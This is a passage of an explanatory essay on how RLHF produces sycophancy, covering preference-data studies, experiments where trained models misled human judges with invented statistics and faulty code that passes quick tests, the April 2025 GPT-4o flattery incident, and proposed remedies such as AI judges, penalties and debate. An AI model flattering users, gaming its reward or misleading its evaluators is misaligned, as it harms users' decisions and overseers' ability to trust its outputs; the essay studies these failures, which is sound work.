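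This is good evidence about these open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about early ChatGPT. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 learned from preferences supplied by language models, so the results don't show what millions of human comparisons would have done. These models also imitated some answers by other chat models, so they may have picked up sycophancy that human feedback had caused in those models.

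Collections of human comparisons also differ in how strongly they favor agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three of them. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was collected from people in five countries to capture a variety of values.

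Much of this preference was reasonable, because agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery. But when users were wrong about morals or relationships, Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment judges leaned slightly against it. The judges' task and situation may therefore matter as much as whether they are human. People do not reliably reward flattery, but some ways of asking them produce data that favours it, and the worked example shows how little bias it takes to push a weakly restrained policy towards flattery.

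### Wrong answers that convince the judges

A warning might stop judges from choosing answers simply because they like being agreed with, but judges who sincerely believe a wrong answer is right are harder to help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistaken beliefs more common. They used tasks with known answers to compare what judges approved with what was correct.

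In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

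| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved. The judges spent at least as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so they weren't getting careless.

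After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests a student would think of. The training rewarded outputs that passed a quick check, and in these experiments that was easier to learn than being right, so the models could have learned this behavior without any intention to deceive.

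The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval, since it checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests. But when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, and it helps explain why developers have turned to rewards checked by a program where they can.

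*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result for language that misleads without necessarily being false. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating. In a product recommendation test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

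The account also describes the rewards, which by then combined several signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

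This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also did not say what the main signal was, so the incident can't show whether paid labellers are harder to flatter than users.

Other research makes it likely that the users' ratings contributed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version came away about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-flattering version. Yet they trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again. In the study's 2025 preprint, people also rated the flattering version's answers about 9% higher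 in quality. Training on thumbs-up ratings from such conversations would therefore reward the model that gave worse advice.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for much the same reason. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the evaluations required before a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

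Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. These changes address the right weakness, since measuring whether users like a model can't show whether they like it for a bad reason. But they depend on the company acting on its experts' doubts when a popular model is ready to launch.

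Chat models continued to flatter users after the withdrawal. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. The human answers probably reflect American norms, so they aren't a universal standard for good advice.

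### Who the judges were

About 40 contractors judged InstructGPT's answers. By 2025, ChatGPT's users, some 500 million a week, were also judging its answers. More judges don't necessarily make the ratings better, because users choose when to press the thumbs-up button and rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this encourages sycophancy, because people who share a misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. They suggest having someone other than the person who asked judge the answers, but they did not test the idea.

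Training for approval can also suppress minority preferences when labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a comforting answer to a blunt one, and the reference model gives each half of the time. The reward model scores the comforting answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. At β = 1, the best policy gives the comforting answer 60% of the time, matching the labellers' split. At β = 0.02, it gives that answer practically every time, even though 40% of labellers preferred the blunt one. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit everyone and promised users more control. But tailoring a model to its user can make it agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

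Two groups of workers did different jobs for OpenAI, though accounts of their conditions often mix them up. The contractors reportedly paid from $15 an hour wrote and ranked answers. Workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, read and labelled passages that described sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and the four he interviewed described lasting psychological harm. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects such material, which helped make ChatGPT fit for release. The Kenyan workers did not choose between ChatGPT's answers, so their preferences did not shape its manner or opinions.

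### Changing the judge

One remedy is to have a language model judge answers by written principles. Anthropic introduced this in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. A model compares two answers according to a principle, such as avoiding harm, and its choices are used to train the reward model. Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. The principles are also public and easy to revise, unlike the reasons behind thousands of labellers' choices.

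An AI judge still has to interpret its principles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into marking criteria, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an AI judge that applied them. After 1,000 steps, criteria that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant principles can reward flattery, but not that they usually do.

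Asking the reward model for truthfulness can also help. Sharma and colleagues placed an explicit request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. When they used this version to select answers, it chose less flattering ones than the ordinary version did. A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the gap between the biased scores and bring agreement back to the reference model's 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty chosen this way changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement. But it leaves the model as sycophantic as it was at the start. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

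Other researchers have tried to help human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about passages that the judges could not read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. Christiano and Irving had hoped for this kind of result years earlier. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have seldom tested such aids on errors that training has made persuasive. They also tried automatic detection, adapting a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted faults almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on the misleading answers that RLHF had produced.

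Anthropic has also tried to teach models the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will behave well in situations its training never covered, where a reward model's scores are least reliable.

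The evidence for this is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself, the models' own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings. Kutasov's result shows that explained values can carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet rely on this.
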